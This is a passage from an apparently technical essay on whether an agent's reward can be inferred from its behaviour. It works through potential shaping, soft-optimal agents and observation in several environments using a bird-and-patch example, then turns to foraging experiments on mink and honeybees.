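| Patch to nest | −0.1 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2.1 |
| Stay at nest | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

A bird flies to the patch and stays there under either the presence reward or the arrival reward. Under the first it does this because it values being in the patch, and under the second because it values going there and strongly dislikes leaving, although it gets nothing from being there.

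Each alternative behaviour also lowers both birds' totals by the same amount. If either bird waits a minute at the nest before setting off, its total falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If either leaves the patch and comes straight back, it loses 1.65. The bird with the arrival reward gains nothing by flying back and forth to collect 0.9 repeatedly, because each return to the nest subtracts 2.1, or 1.05 after discounting, so a round trip from the nest loses 0.15. The other bird also loses 0.15 on that trip, through the penalties for flying. An observer could not tell these birds apart in this habitat, however long they watched.

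This holds only if the future is endless. If the bird's day ends after T steps and nothing afterwards matters to it, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes, and it favours paths that end in the patch. With one move left, a bird at the nest with the presence reward stays put, because flying would lose it 0.1 and the day would end before it could feed, but a bird with the arrival reward flies and gains 0.9. The usual definition of potential shaping therefore requires the potential to be zero in any state where a path ends.

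A deadline can therefore help the observer. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a soft-optimal agent's reward, up to a constant, from its choices in the run-up to a known deadline. This requires that the reward stays the same over time, that the agent's actions differ enough in where they lead, and that the observer knows what each final state is worth to the agent. For a real bird, being in the patch at dusk may be worth something the next morning. If it is worth two units, a bird with the presence reward also takes the last flight, and an observer who doesn't know this value again can't tell which reward the bird has.

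### Any value function will do

The exact result for soft-optimal agents is a theorem by Cao and colleagues. Their agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how random the choices are. When λ is large the agent chooses almost evenly between its actions, and as λ approaches zero it almost always takes the best one. Its policy is

π(a | s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ ),

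where V(s) now includes the expected bonuses for randomness. Taking logarithms and writing out Q(s, a) gives

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The observer knows the left side but neither r nor V. The theorem is that any function v can serve as V. Once the observer has chosen v, the only matching reward is

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The equation before it already shows that no other reward can match. We still need to check that an agent with this reward has the value function v. For such an agent, V(s) must equal λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum runs over the actions. If v gives the value of future states, then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the sum equals exp(v(s)/λ) and V(s) = v(s). Because the agent discounts the future, only one value function is consistent with a given reward, so the agent's value function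 must be v. Its policy is then π.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, the values v(s), one for each state. With ten states and two actions, for example, the observer has to infer twenty rewards from ten independent probabilities.

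The bird has four rewards and two independent probabilities. If it has the presence reward and is soft-optimal with λ = 1, it stays in the patch 81% of the time and flies there from the nest 57% of the time. Here are three of the infinitely many rewards that produce exactly these percentages:

| v(nest) | v(patch) | Nest to patch | Stay at nest | Stay in patch | Patch to nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
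| 1.67 | 2.41 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 1.67 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −2.10 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.84 | −0.21 | −1.68 |

The top row is the presence reward. The middle row is the arrival reward, which has the same v except at the patch, where v is lower by the patch's potential of 2. The bottom row is the logarithm of the policy. In general, two rewards give a soft-optimal agent the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

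Econometricians had this result much earlier. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two utility functions producing the same choice probabilities in their models can differ only by a potential. They also proved that the choice probabilities determine the whole utility function if the observer already knows the utility of one action in every state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones such as a bird's position and speed. They consider tasks of fixed length whose reward can differ at each step, so a deadline doesn't remove the ambiguity. The reward is again determined up to potential shaping, but it can also change freely on any set of situations that a soft-optimal agent has zero probability of reaching. For example,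 if the bird's landing point varies continuously, changing the reward at one exact point doesn't affect its behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as food and flying time. Some changes to the weights may amount to potential shaping, and these leave the fit to the data unchanged. They are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher can find them before collecting any data.

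The theorem takes λ and γ as given. Doubling both λ and v doubles every reward but leaves the policy unchanged, so choices alone cannot reveal the scale of the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the equivalent of λ to 1 and measures rewards in those units. It also takes the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices needs further assumptions or other information.

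### Why graded choices reveal more

A soft-optimal agent's probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Comparing two actions in the same state eliminates V(s) and leaves

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log[ π(a | s)/π(b | s) ].

With λ = 1, choosing the patch over the nest 57% of the time means flying there is worth 0.27 more than staying at the nest. An 81% chance of remaining in the patch means remaining is worth 1.47 more than leaving. If the bird always took the best action, the observer would learn only that both differences are positive.

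Under the presence reward, a bird that always takes the best action flies to the patch and stays there at any flight cost below 1, so it behaves the same whether the cost is 0.1 or 0.5. For a soft-optimal bird, however, raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of flying to the patch from 57% to 49% and raises the chance of staying there from 81% to 88%.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify exactly what each kind of policy determines. For an optimal agent, they assume that it sometimes takes every action that ties for best. A reward then fits the observed policy if and only if there is some function Ψ for which

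r(s, a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that the agent takes and strict inequality for the others. Ψ is the value function, and as in Cao and colleagues' theorem, the observer can choose it freely. The observer can also choose how far each rejected action falls short, as long as the shortfall is positive. For the bird, that means two values and two shortfalls, or four free numbers for four rewards. A soft-optimal bird's probabilities fix both shortfalls and leave only the two values free.

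The strict inequality rules out the constant reward, which Ng and Russell's condition allows, because this agent would sometimes take every action if all were equally good. The copied reward satisfies the inequality because it makes every rejected action strictly worse.

Skalse and colleagues show that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping for two kinds of agent. The first, which is the agent in Cao and colleagues' theorem, gets a bonus for randomness and takes its own future randomness into account. The second values each action as if it would act perfectly from then on, but still chooses with some randomness. Although the kind of ambiguity is the same for both, the feasible sets generally differ, so an observer who assumes the wrong kind of agent can end up with a set that doesn't contain the true reward.

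Rewards that depend on the next state introduce one more ambiguity, for both optimal and soft-optimal agents. Suppose a bird that stays in the patch finds a caterpillar half the time. A reward of 2 for finding one and 0 for finding nothing has the same average as a reward of 1 in either case, and only the average affects the bird's choices. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves these averages a redistribution.

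Observers also see only the states that the agent visits. A soft-optimal agent eventually tries every action, so it visits every state it can reach. An optimal bird that starts in the patch never leaves, so the observer never finds out what it would do at the nest. Suppose staying at the nest gave a reward of 2 a minute, twice as much as the patch. Moving there would be worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.9 to the bird, and staying in the patch is worth 2, so it would still stay. An observer who has seen this bird only in the patch therefore cannot conclude that it prefers the patch to the nest.

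The extra information from graded choices is only as reliable as the assumption about why the choices vary. If the bird leaves the patch 19% of the time because of a hawk that the observer didn't notice, the logarithm of 81/19 doesn't measure how much better it is to stay. The calculation also needs a lot of data on rare actions. With λ = 1, an action the agent takes once in 10,000 times is worth 2.3 units less than one it takes once in 1,000 times, but a few hundred observations could not distinguish the two.

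### Fixing one payoff in each state

Potential shaping leaves one free number per state, so knowing the payoff of one action in each state is enough to remove that freedom. Econometricians call the action with the known payoff an anchor action. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, for example, the anchor is replacing the engine, and Kang notes that the researcher specifies its payoff as part of the model instead of estimating it.

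In the nest-and-patch example, the reward the observer infers depends on the choice of anchor. If the observer assumes that staying put has zero reward in both places, only the arrival reward fits the soft-optimal bird's percentages. If the observer assumes instead that each flight has a reward of −0.1, only the presence reward fits. If flights are assumed to have zero reward, staying must be worth 1.1 a minute in the patch and 0.1 at the nest.

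Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any policy a soft-optimal agent could follow is compatible with any anchor. This is convenient for estimation, but it also means the choices cannot show that the anchor is wrong. An observer has evidence for the presence reward if they have measured the energy cost of a flight and have reason to think it enters the bird's reward at that rate, but setting the reward for staying put to zero because zero is a natural default gives them no evidence that the bird values arriving.

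Restricting the form of the reward can do better, because the data may contradict the restriction. Suppose the observer assumes, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on where the bird is. A soft-optimal bird should then be as likely to be in the patch next minute if it is now at the nest as if it is now in the patch, because its choice affects only where it goes next. The observed chances are 81% from the patch and 57% from the nest, so no reward of this form fits. If both had been 73%, the observer could have concluded that a minute in the patch is worth exactly 2 more than a minute at the nest. Ng and Russell's condition for an optimal bird would have shown only that a minute in the patch is worth at least as much as one at the nest.

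Even this restriction does not always determine the reward up to a constant. Whether it does depends on how the agent can move between states. Suppose a bird spends every day in one of several patches and every night in one of several roosts, where each day and each night is one step and γ = 0.5. Adding 1 to the reward for every patch and subtracting 2 from the reward for every roost does not change the bird's choices, because each gain of 1 by day is cancelled by a discounted loss of 0.5 × 2 that night. The bird's choices show which patch and which roost it prefers, but not whether it prefers days to nights. Cao and colleagues use the same construction in their proof for tasks with a deadline.

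### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues treat both the source of the data and the use of an inferred reward as functions of the reward. The use might be to calculate the best policy or to predict what the agent will do next. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a particular use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result.

To make a machine copy the bird in the same habitat, an engineer needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the bird's own. Every reward in either feasible set meets this condition.

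However, Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may also matter how the inferred reward ranks the other policies. Data from an optimal agent can leave that ranking undetermined. Suppose one bird loses 0.1 for each flight and another gains 0.1, and their rewards otherwise match the presence reward. Both birds go to the patch and stay. But sitting at the nest for ever is worth 0 to both, while flying back and forth for ever is worth −0.2 to the first and 0.2 to the second. A machine that never learned to stay in the patch could settle on either sitting at the nest or flying back and forth, depending on which of these rewards the engineer had inferred.

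Data from a soft-optimal agent are enough to determine such rankings. Potential shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so van der Laan and colleagues can use the logarithm of the observed policy as a stand-in for the true reward. In the nest-and-patch example, this stand-in gives −0.77 for flying to the patch and staying, −1.67 for sitting at the nest and −1.87 for flying back and forth. The presence reward gives 0.9, 0 and −0.2, so the gaps between the policies are the same, up to rounding. Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the stand-in correctly predicts what the agent would do if someone removed some of its options, for instance by taking a treatment off a doctor's list, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. An observer can therefore answer some questions about new circumstances without knowing the reward.

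These comparisons work only between policies that start from the same place. Suppose a keeper wants to release the bird wherever it will be better off. Under the presence reward, an optimal bird can expect a total of 2 from the patch and 0.9 from the nest, so the keeper should choose the patch. Under the arrival reward, it can expect 0 from the patch and 0.9 from the nest, so the keeper should choose the nest. The bird's behaviour fits both rewards equally well, even if the keeper records every choice it makes. Seeing it fly to the patch at every opportunity doesn't help, because a bird with the arrival reward does that too, since it is rewarded for making the flight.

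The ambiguity can also matter when an action's likely results change. If the patch becomes richer and the bird finds a caterpillar 80% of the time, a reward of 2 for each find averages 1.6 a minute, while a reward of 1 whether or not it finds one still averages 1.

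## Does watching the agent in several environments settle the matter?

Two rewards that fit an agent's behaviour equally well in one environment can make different actions optimal in another. Watching the agent in a second environment can therefore rule out rewards that further observation in the first could not. This works only if the environments differ in the right way and the agent adapts to the change.

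### Closing the door

The two birds from the previous section both fly to the patch and stay there. The bird with the presence reward is rewarded for being in the patch and loses 0.1 for each flight. The bird with the arrival reward gets 0.9 for flying to the patch and nothing for being there. As before, γ = 0.5.

Now suppose the nest and the patch are in two halves of an aviary, and a keeper closes the door between them. A bird that tries to fly through pushes against the door and stays where it is. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, a push earns the same reward as a flight did. Under the presence reward, a bird at the nest loses 0.1 with each push and gains nothing, so it stops pushing. A bird with the arrival reward gets 0.9 for each push, so it pushes forever, for a discounted total of 1.8.

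The two rewards favour different behaviour when the door is closed because potential shaping uses the dynamics of the open aviary. The arrival reward for flying to the patch includes an extra 1, the discounted potential of the patch. That extra is correct only if the flight reaches the patch. With the door closed, the flight doesn't reach it, but the bird still gets the 0.9.

Soft-optimal birds with λ = 1 show the difference in their percentages:

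| Door | Reward | Tries to leave the nest | Stays in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Either | 57% | 81% |
| Closed | Presence | 48% | 75% |
| Closed | Arrival | 71% | 89% |

The soft-optimal bird's behaviour in the two worlds determines its reward up to a constant. Suppose two rewards both fit the percentages in both worlds. In the open aviary, they must differ by v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v. This difference is v(nest) − 0.5v(patch) for flying from the nest and v(nest) − 0.5v(nest) for staying there. With the door closed, both actions leave the bird at the nest, so the two rewards must differ by the same amount for both. The two expressions must therefore be equal, which requires v(patch) = v(nest). If v equals c in both places, the two rewards differ by c/2 everywhere, which doesn't affect the bird's behaviour.

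The observer can also calculate the reward directly. When the door is closed, the bird's future is the same whatever it does, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards. The 48% shows that flying from the nest earns 0.1 less than staying, and the 75% shows that staying in the patch earns 1.1 more than flying. With the door open, flying from the nest is worth 0.27 more than staying. The change of 0.37 is the discounted advantage of being in the patch, so V(patch) − V(nest) = 0.74. The observer can put this into the equation for the open aviary and find that staying in the patch earns 1 more per minute than staying at the nest.

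The closed door alone would not have been enough, because a bird that cannot move never shows which place it prefers. If the bird always takes the best action, even both worlds together give only inequalities. An observer who somehow knew that a minute in the patch was worth 1 more than a minute at the nest would learn only that a flight lowers the bird's reward by more than 0 but less than 1.

### When two environments are enough

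Cao and colleagues proved that observing a soft-optimal agent in two environments identifies its reward up to a constant if the environments' dynamics or discount factors differ enough. This condition is hard to check in practice, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check it by calculation.

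Suppose two soft-optimal experts share a reward but act in different environments with the same n states. Each has its own value function, so there are 2n unknown values. For every state and action, the reward worked out from one expert must equal the reward worked out from the other:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

This gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action. To form the matrix of coefficients, write the block

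[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ  I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

for each action a and stack the blocks. Here T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. (The minus sign that belongs in front of the right-hand half doesn't affect the result.) The rank of the matrix is the number of equations that are independent of one another. It can never reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions without changing any choice. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

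For the bird with the open and the closed door, there are four equations in four unknowns and the rank is 3, as required. The rank condition doesn't involve the policies, so an observer can check whether a pair of environments will be informative before watching the agent.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed the rank test, one where chance replaced the agent's chosen move 20% of the time and one where it did so 40% of the time. The dynamics can be the same if the discount factors differ and the actions lead to sufficiently different places. For example, two birds in the open aviary that share a reward but differ in patience would reveal that reward as well as the door does.

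Observing several environments can still fail to identify the rewards when the environments have more structure. Suppose it rains in some minutes and not in others, whatever the bird does. The observer watches with the door open and with it closed, and rain may be more common on one occasion than on the other. Adding the same amount to every reward during rain changes none of the bird's choices in either environment, because the bird cannot affect how long it spends in the rain. There are now four states, so identification requires a rank of 7, but the rank is at most 6. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable that changes independently of the agent and of everything else prevents identification, however many environments the observer adds. The day-night cycle in the earlier example of patches and roosts is another such variable.

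A pair can also pass the test and still be of little use. Suppose that instead of closing the door, the keeper lets it stick one time in ten. The rank is still 3, but the bird with the presence reward now tries to leave the nest 56% of the time and the bird with the arrival reward 58%. An observer would need to see thousands of choices to tell the two birds apart, compared with a few dozen when the door is closed.

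The rank is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics, so Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety based on the matrix's second smallest singular value. This value measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent equation. With k actions, it must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition table. For the closed door the value is 0.29, and the requirement reduces to ε < 0.29. This would still hold if a door that the observer believes is shut let the bird through about one time in seven. For the sticking door the margin is only 0.02. Even within the margin, the observer knows only that the two worlds can identify the reward, and calculating it from the wrong dynamics would still give wrong numbers.

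### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can design environments by setting any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states. The agent always takes a best action, and its reward depends only on the state.

The observer first compares states in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. In each pair, the agent can either stay in its current state or move to the other one, so its choice shows which has the higher reward. One environment can include all the pairs in a round. With d states, about log₂ d environments are enough to find the state with the highest reward, and about as many more to find the one with the lowest.

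The observer then makes the best and worst states inescapable and offers the agent a gamble in every other state. The agent can stay there for ever, or it can move to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, an agent that stays when α = 0.5 values its current state at 0.5 or more. If it takes the gamble when α = 0.25, it values the state at 0.75 or less. Each new environment halves the range of possible values for every state at once. The observer needs fewer than thirty environments to find the rewards of 1,024 states to within 0.01 on this scale.

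The choice of zero and unit remains open, and no experiment can rule out that the agent's reward is the same everywhere. This is still a much stronger result than one environment allows, but few observers can change an environment arbitrarily, and Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to suppose that they can.

They therefore also study an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments. For each environment, the observer calculates the volume of candidate rewards that the agent's least informative response would rule out, then picks the environment where this volume is largest. Suppose a state's reward is between 0 and 1. Offering the gamble with α = 0.9 would rule out 90% of the range if the agent took it, but only 10% if it stayed. With α = 0.5, either response rules out half, so the observer chooses 0.5. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor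 more environments than the best possible plan.

They tested the rule in simulated 10 × 10 mazes where the observer could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Walls can reveal the trade-off between two rewarding squares. If an agent prefers a square 4 steps away to one 11 steps away, and γ is 0.8, the nearer square's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the farther one's. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. With a single maze, even the lowest error was above 5.

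The later *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the observer change the task's known reward instead of the dynamics. In every state the agent can stay or go to a reference state whose total reward is zero. If it stays when the known reward is −0.3, its own reward for that state must be at least 0.3. Each demonstration again halves the range of possible rewards for all states at once. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate each of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward. To use this method on a bird, a biologist would have to know how much reward a given amount of food provides, which is part of what the biologist is trying to find out.

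The same work also covers a learner that doesn't choose its tasks. It acts for a person, who demonstrates the right behaviour only when the learner's policy falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards, acts on the one at the centre, and discards half of the ellipsoid after each correction. With d unknown rewards, it makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes. That is about 1,065 for ten unknowns and ε = 0.1, so the guarantee is loose. In the worst case, any method makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). The learner may never identify the reward. If it faces the same task every day, it learns nothing after the first demonstration, but it doesn't need to know more to do that task.

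### Rewards that depend on where the action leads

It is a little odd that the bird pushes at a closed door forever. If it values going to the patch, we would expect its reward to come when it gets there, not when it tries. So suppose the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

The arrival reward now has to include the potential of the state the bird reaches. A push from the nest leaves the bird at the nest, where the potential is 0, so shaping adds nothing and the bird loses 0.1. A push from the patch leaves it in the patch, so its reward is −0.1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1.1, compared with 0 for staying. The presence reward gives the same gaps of 0.1 and 1.1. Both birds stop pushing, and if they are soft-optimal, both produce the 48% and 75% in the table.

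No other change to the dynamics would separate them either, because the potentials cancel whatever the dynamics are. Closing the door provides two more percentages, but it also adds two unknown rewards, for pushing at the closed door from each side, so the ambiguity is as large as before.

The proofs that two environments suffice therefore assume that the reward for an attempt is the same whatever its outcome. Amin and Singh's scheme avoids the problem by making the reward depend only on the state. An observer who adopts either restriction needs a reason for it, such as evidence that the bird feels the effort of a flight whether or not it succeeds.

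The remaining ambiguity does not matter for predicting behaviour, but no experiment with the dynamics can show the keeper whether the bird is better off in the patch or at the nest.

### Using a recovered reward in new dynamics

An observer who wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts also gives the right policy in a third environment. The third environment adds n unknown values and a new set of equations. If the rank of the system rises by exactly n, the new equations only determine the new values, so watching an expert there would teach the observer nothing more about the reward.

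One test used a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent about. The agent can't affect the wind, so its reward is not identifiable. After four experts had been observed under different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, yet the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern. A second test modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two environments gave a rank of 552, far short of the 799 needed for identification, but the recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour in a third environment, where the productivity shocks were at least fifteen times as large. The reason may be the same as in the rain example, where not knowing whether a bird minds rain matters only if the bird can find shelter.

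When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could identify it exactly from the original two environments, rather than only up to a constant. They knew the assumption was correct because they had built the model, but someone studying a real firm would have to justify it.

Other researchers try to transfer a reward from a single source environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a test track when the learned policy has to work on city streets. The method requires that:

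- the two environments share their states, actions and reward, and the reward depends only on state and action;
- the expert is soft-optimal in the source environment;
- the data cover the situations that matter in the new one;
- the researcher fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy.

Hao and colleagues show that if one estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans with it, errors in solving the source equations affect the plan in direct proportion. Solving the equations for both environments together cancels this direct effect and leaves only a second-order one, so halving the error cuts its effect to about a quarter. Errors from limited data on either environment's transitions remain. Hao and colleagues report that tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with this analysis.

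The last requirement serves the same purpose as an anchor action, and better estimation cannot correct a wrong choice in it. An observer who watches the bird only with the door open and assumes that staying put earns nothing will again infer the arrival reward. If the bird has the presence reward, the observer will predict that it pushes at a closed door 71% of the time, but the true figure is 48%.

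In games, the other player's strategy is part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a strategy and a soft-optimal follower who responds, such as rangers who set patrols and a poacher. For illustration, suppose rangers guard a site half the time. One poacher's reward there is 4 when the site is unguarded and −2 when it is guarded, while another's rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. Both average 1, so the poachers respond identically to this patrol. If the rangers guard the site all the time, the first poacher has good reason to stay away and the second may keep coming.

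Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, watching a follower respond to one fixed strategy cannot reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data. They therefore let the leader choose informative strategies as it goes along. They aim to infer a reward that leads to a good strategy, even if it isn't the follower's exact reward. If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's loss after K interactions is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee a loss below order √(d/K) in every game. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions, but they differ by a factor of √d.

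### An agent that does not adapt

All these results assume that the agent keeps the same objective in every environment and works out its best behaviour afresh in each. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single agent whose surroundings change over time, but only if its reward stays fixed and it adapts to the changes. Likewise, an agent's choices in Amin and Singh's gambles are no evidence of its objective if it hasn't learned the new odds.

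The data can sometimes show that the assumption is false. Opening the door makes flying from the nest more attractive by the discounted advantage of being in the patch, and flying from the patch less attractive by the same amount. The log odds of flying must therefore rise at the nest by as much as they fall in the patch. For the bird with the presence reward, both changes are 0.37. Now suppose being shut in makes a bird restless, so it pushes from the nest 60% of the time while the other three percentages stay the same. The log odds at the nest then fall by 0.14 when the door opens, so no single reward fits both worlds.

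But a bird that doesn't adapt at all passes this check. Suppose it keeps trying to leave the nest 57% of the time and staying in the patch 81% of the time, from habit or because it hasn't noticed that the door is closed. Both changes are then zero. The observer concludes that being in the patch has no advantage over being at the nest, and the inferred reward is again the copied one, the logarithm of the bird's policy plus a constant.

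Adding environments would not expose the mistake. A soft-optimal agent whose reward is the logarithm of its policy has a value of zero in every state under any dynamics, so it would behave the same way everywhere. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent never adjusts to its surroundings or adjusts perfectly and values those actions for their own sake. The observer needs other evidence, such as whether the bird has learned that the door is closed.

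## Have experiments told rival currencies apart in animals?

Experiments have told some rival currencies apart, but fewer than biologists once thought. The nectar loads of honeybees fit energetic efficiency better than net energy per second, while starlings' choices between walking and flying for food fit net energy per second better. Several bumble bee studies seemed to support net energy per second, but their results fit efficiency equally well.

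### Leaving the maximised quantity open

Most such experiments start from a short list of currencies. In their inverse optimality approach, McFarland and Houston instead assume that the animal maximises something, place as few restrictions as possible on what that might be, and try to infer it from the animal's choices.

*A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour* (Grafen, 2002) presents a model of this kind for research on animal welfare. Farmers often control or prevent reproduction, so what a farmed animal maximises may have little to do with fitness. Researchers may also want to know how much an animal values play even if they don't know why play is adaptive.

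In Grafen's model, an animal repeats a cycle of activities such as feeding, drinking and resting. Each activity a has a function fₐ(t), the benefit of doing it for a time t, and a function gₐ(t), the benefit of going without it for a time t. For feeding, g is negative because the animal uses up its food. The benefit rate for each activity is

bₐ = (sum of fₐ over all bouts + sum of gₐ over all gaps) / length of the cycle,

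and the animal chooses the order and length of its bouts to maximise a utility u(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ).

The model includes timing, which matters when access takes effort. Half an hour of feeding behind a heavy door takes one push if the animal feeds without a break, but three if it feeds ten minutes at a time. Grafen simulated a mink with doors to its food and water. When both doors became heavier, all its bouts became longer, because a longer cycle means fewer pushes per hour. When only the door to the water became heavier, the best sequence had fewer but longer drinks.

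When its needs were easy to meet, the simulated mink had time to spare, so it lost nothing by feeding inefficiently. An observer would have been wrong to infer from its slow feeding that food mattered little.

Grafen chose the functions f, g and u himself and calculated the behaviour from them. He left inferring the functions from data for later work. If none of the three functions is fixed in advance, the model could fit almost any orderly response to a heavier door.

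### What mink will push for

Grafen designed his model around experiments on farmed mink. Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, describe how the animals pushed open weighted doors to reach different resources. In one experiment, 16 mink lived in cages with free food, water and a nest, and doors led to seven other compartments. One was empty, and others held a water bath, a second nest, a tunnel or toys. The researchers raised the weight on the doors in steps up to 1,250 g, more than an average female mink weighs.

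The mink visited every compartment less often as the doors became heavier, but they stayed longer each time. For some resources, including the bath, the total time did not fall. Suppose a mink takes four five-minute swims when the door is light and two ten-minute swims when it is heavy. A researcher who counts visits will conclude that demand for swimming has halved, while one who times them will conclude that it hasn't changed. The mink also used the resources more intensely after pushing through a heavier door, so minutes are not a reliable unit either.

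In the economist's model, a shopper buys quantities x and y at prices p and q and cannot spend more than a budget b. Grafen objects to applying this model to mink by treating the weight on a door as a price, because nothing forces a mink to keep its total pushing constant. Weight in grams may also be the wrong scale, since the burden on the mink might rise with, for example, the square root of the weight.

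Cooper and Mason therefore compared the heaviest door that each mink would open for each resource. The resulting ranking does not depend on the scale. If a heavier door is always worse, a mink that will push 2 kg to reach the bath but only 1 kg to reach the tunnel values entry to the bath more, though not necessarily twice as much.

The range of weights also has to be wide enough to rank the resources. In the first experiment, most mink could still open the heaviest door for several resources, so those resources could not be ranked against each other. Another 16 mink then faced doors of up to 3,000 g, including one that led to food, for comparison. They opened heavier doors for food and swimming water than for tunnels, water bowls, toys or an empty compartment.

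Physiological evidence supports this ranking. When the researchers denied the mink access to food or the swimming pool, the animals produced more of the stress hormone cortisol and kept trying to get in. They did neither when denied the other resources. Mason and Cooper report that the cortisol response to losing the pool was indistinguishable from the response to losing food.

The door tests show that swimming water matters to mink, but not why. A mink might be after contact with water, exercise or a chance of finding prey, and any of these would make it push the same door. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the bath, for instance by making it too shallow to swim in. The mink made little effort to reach a water bowl, which already suggests that they did not visit the bath to drink.

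### A choice on which two currencies disagree

To separate two currencies, an experimenter needs a choice that they rank differently. Suppose an animal can make either of these trips, again and again:

| Trip | Energy gained | Energy spent | Time | Net rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 J | 20 J | 50 s | 1.6 J/s | 5 |
| B | 100 J | 40 J | 30 s | 2.0 J/s | 2.5 |

Net rate is energy gained minus energy spent, divided by time. Efficiency is energy gained divided by energy spent. An animal that maximises its net rate should choose B, and one that maximises efficiency should choose A. Some biologists instead define efficiency as net gain divided by energy spent, which lowers both efficiencies by 1 and doesn't change their order.

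If trip A takes 30 seconds, its net rate rises to 2.7 J/s and both currencies favour it. An animal that chooses A, however often, then gives no evidence for one currency over the other. The two disagree only if A takes more than 40 seconds. Researchers can use this calculation, like the rank condition for pairs of environments, to check whether an experiment can be informative before running it.

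### Honeybees that leave with room to spare

Honeybees carry nectar home in a pouch called the crop, and they often leave a food source before the crop is full, even when the source is not running out. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, asked whether the energy needed to carry nectar could explain this.

If nectar weighed nothing, a bee at a steady food source should fill its crop under either currency. Each flower would add the same energy for the same time and effort, and a longer stay would spread the cost of the journey over more nectar. But a loaded bee uses more energy in flight, by roughly 1% of its unloaded rate for each extra milligram. If N is the number of flowers, the energy spent flying between them is

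a₀(N − 1)τ + awτN(N − 1)/2,

where τ is the flying time between flowers, a₀ is the unloaded bee's rate of energy use, w is the load from each flower and a is the increase in that rate per unit of load. The cost of carrying nectar is the second term, which grows roughly with the square of N, so at some point another flower is no longer worthwhile.

The two currencies put that point in different places. For a flying time of 20 seconds and average values for everything else, the model predicts 55 flowers, about a full crop, if the bee maximises its net rate. It predicts only 19 if the bee maximises efficiency. The published parameters give approximately these results:

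| Flowers visited | Net energy per trip | Time per trip | Net rate | Net energy per joule spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 173 J | 869 s | 0.20 J/s | 9.9 |
| 55 | 495 J | 2,021 s | 0.245 J/s | 8.7 |

Leaving after 19 flowers reduces the bee's net rate by about a fifth and the energy it spends on each joule it delivers by about an eighth.

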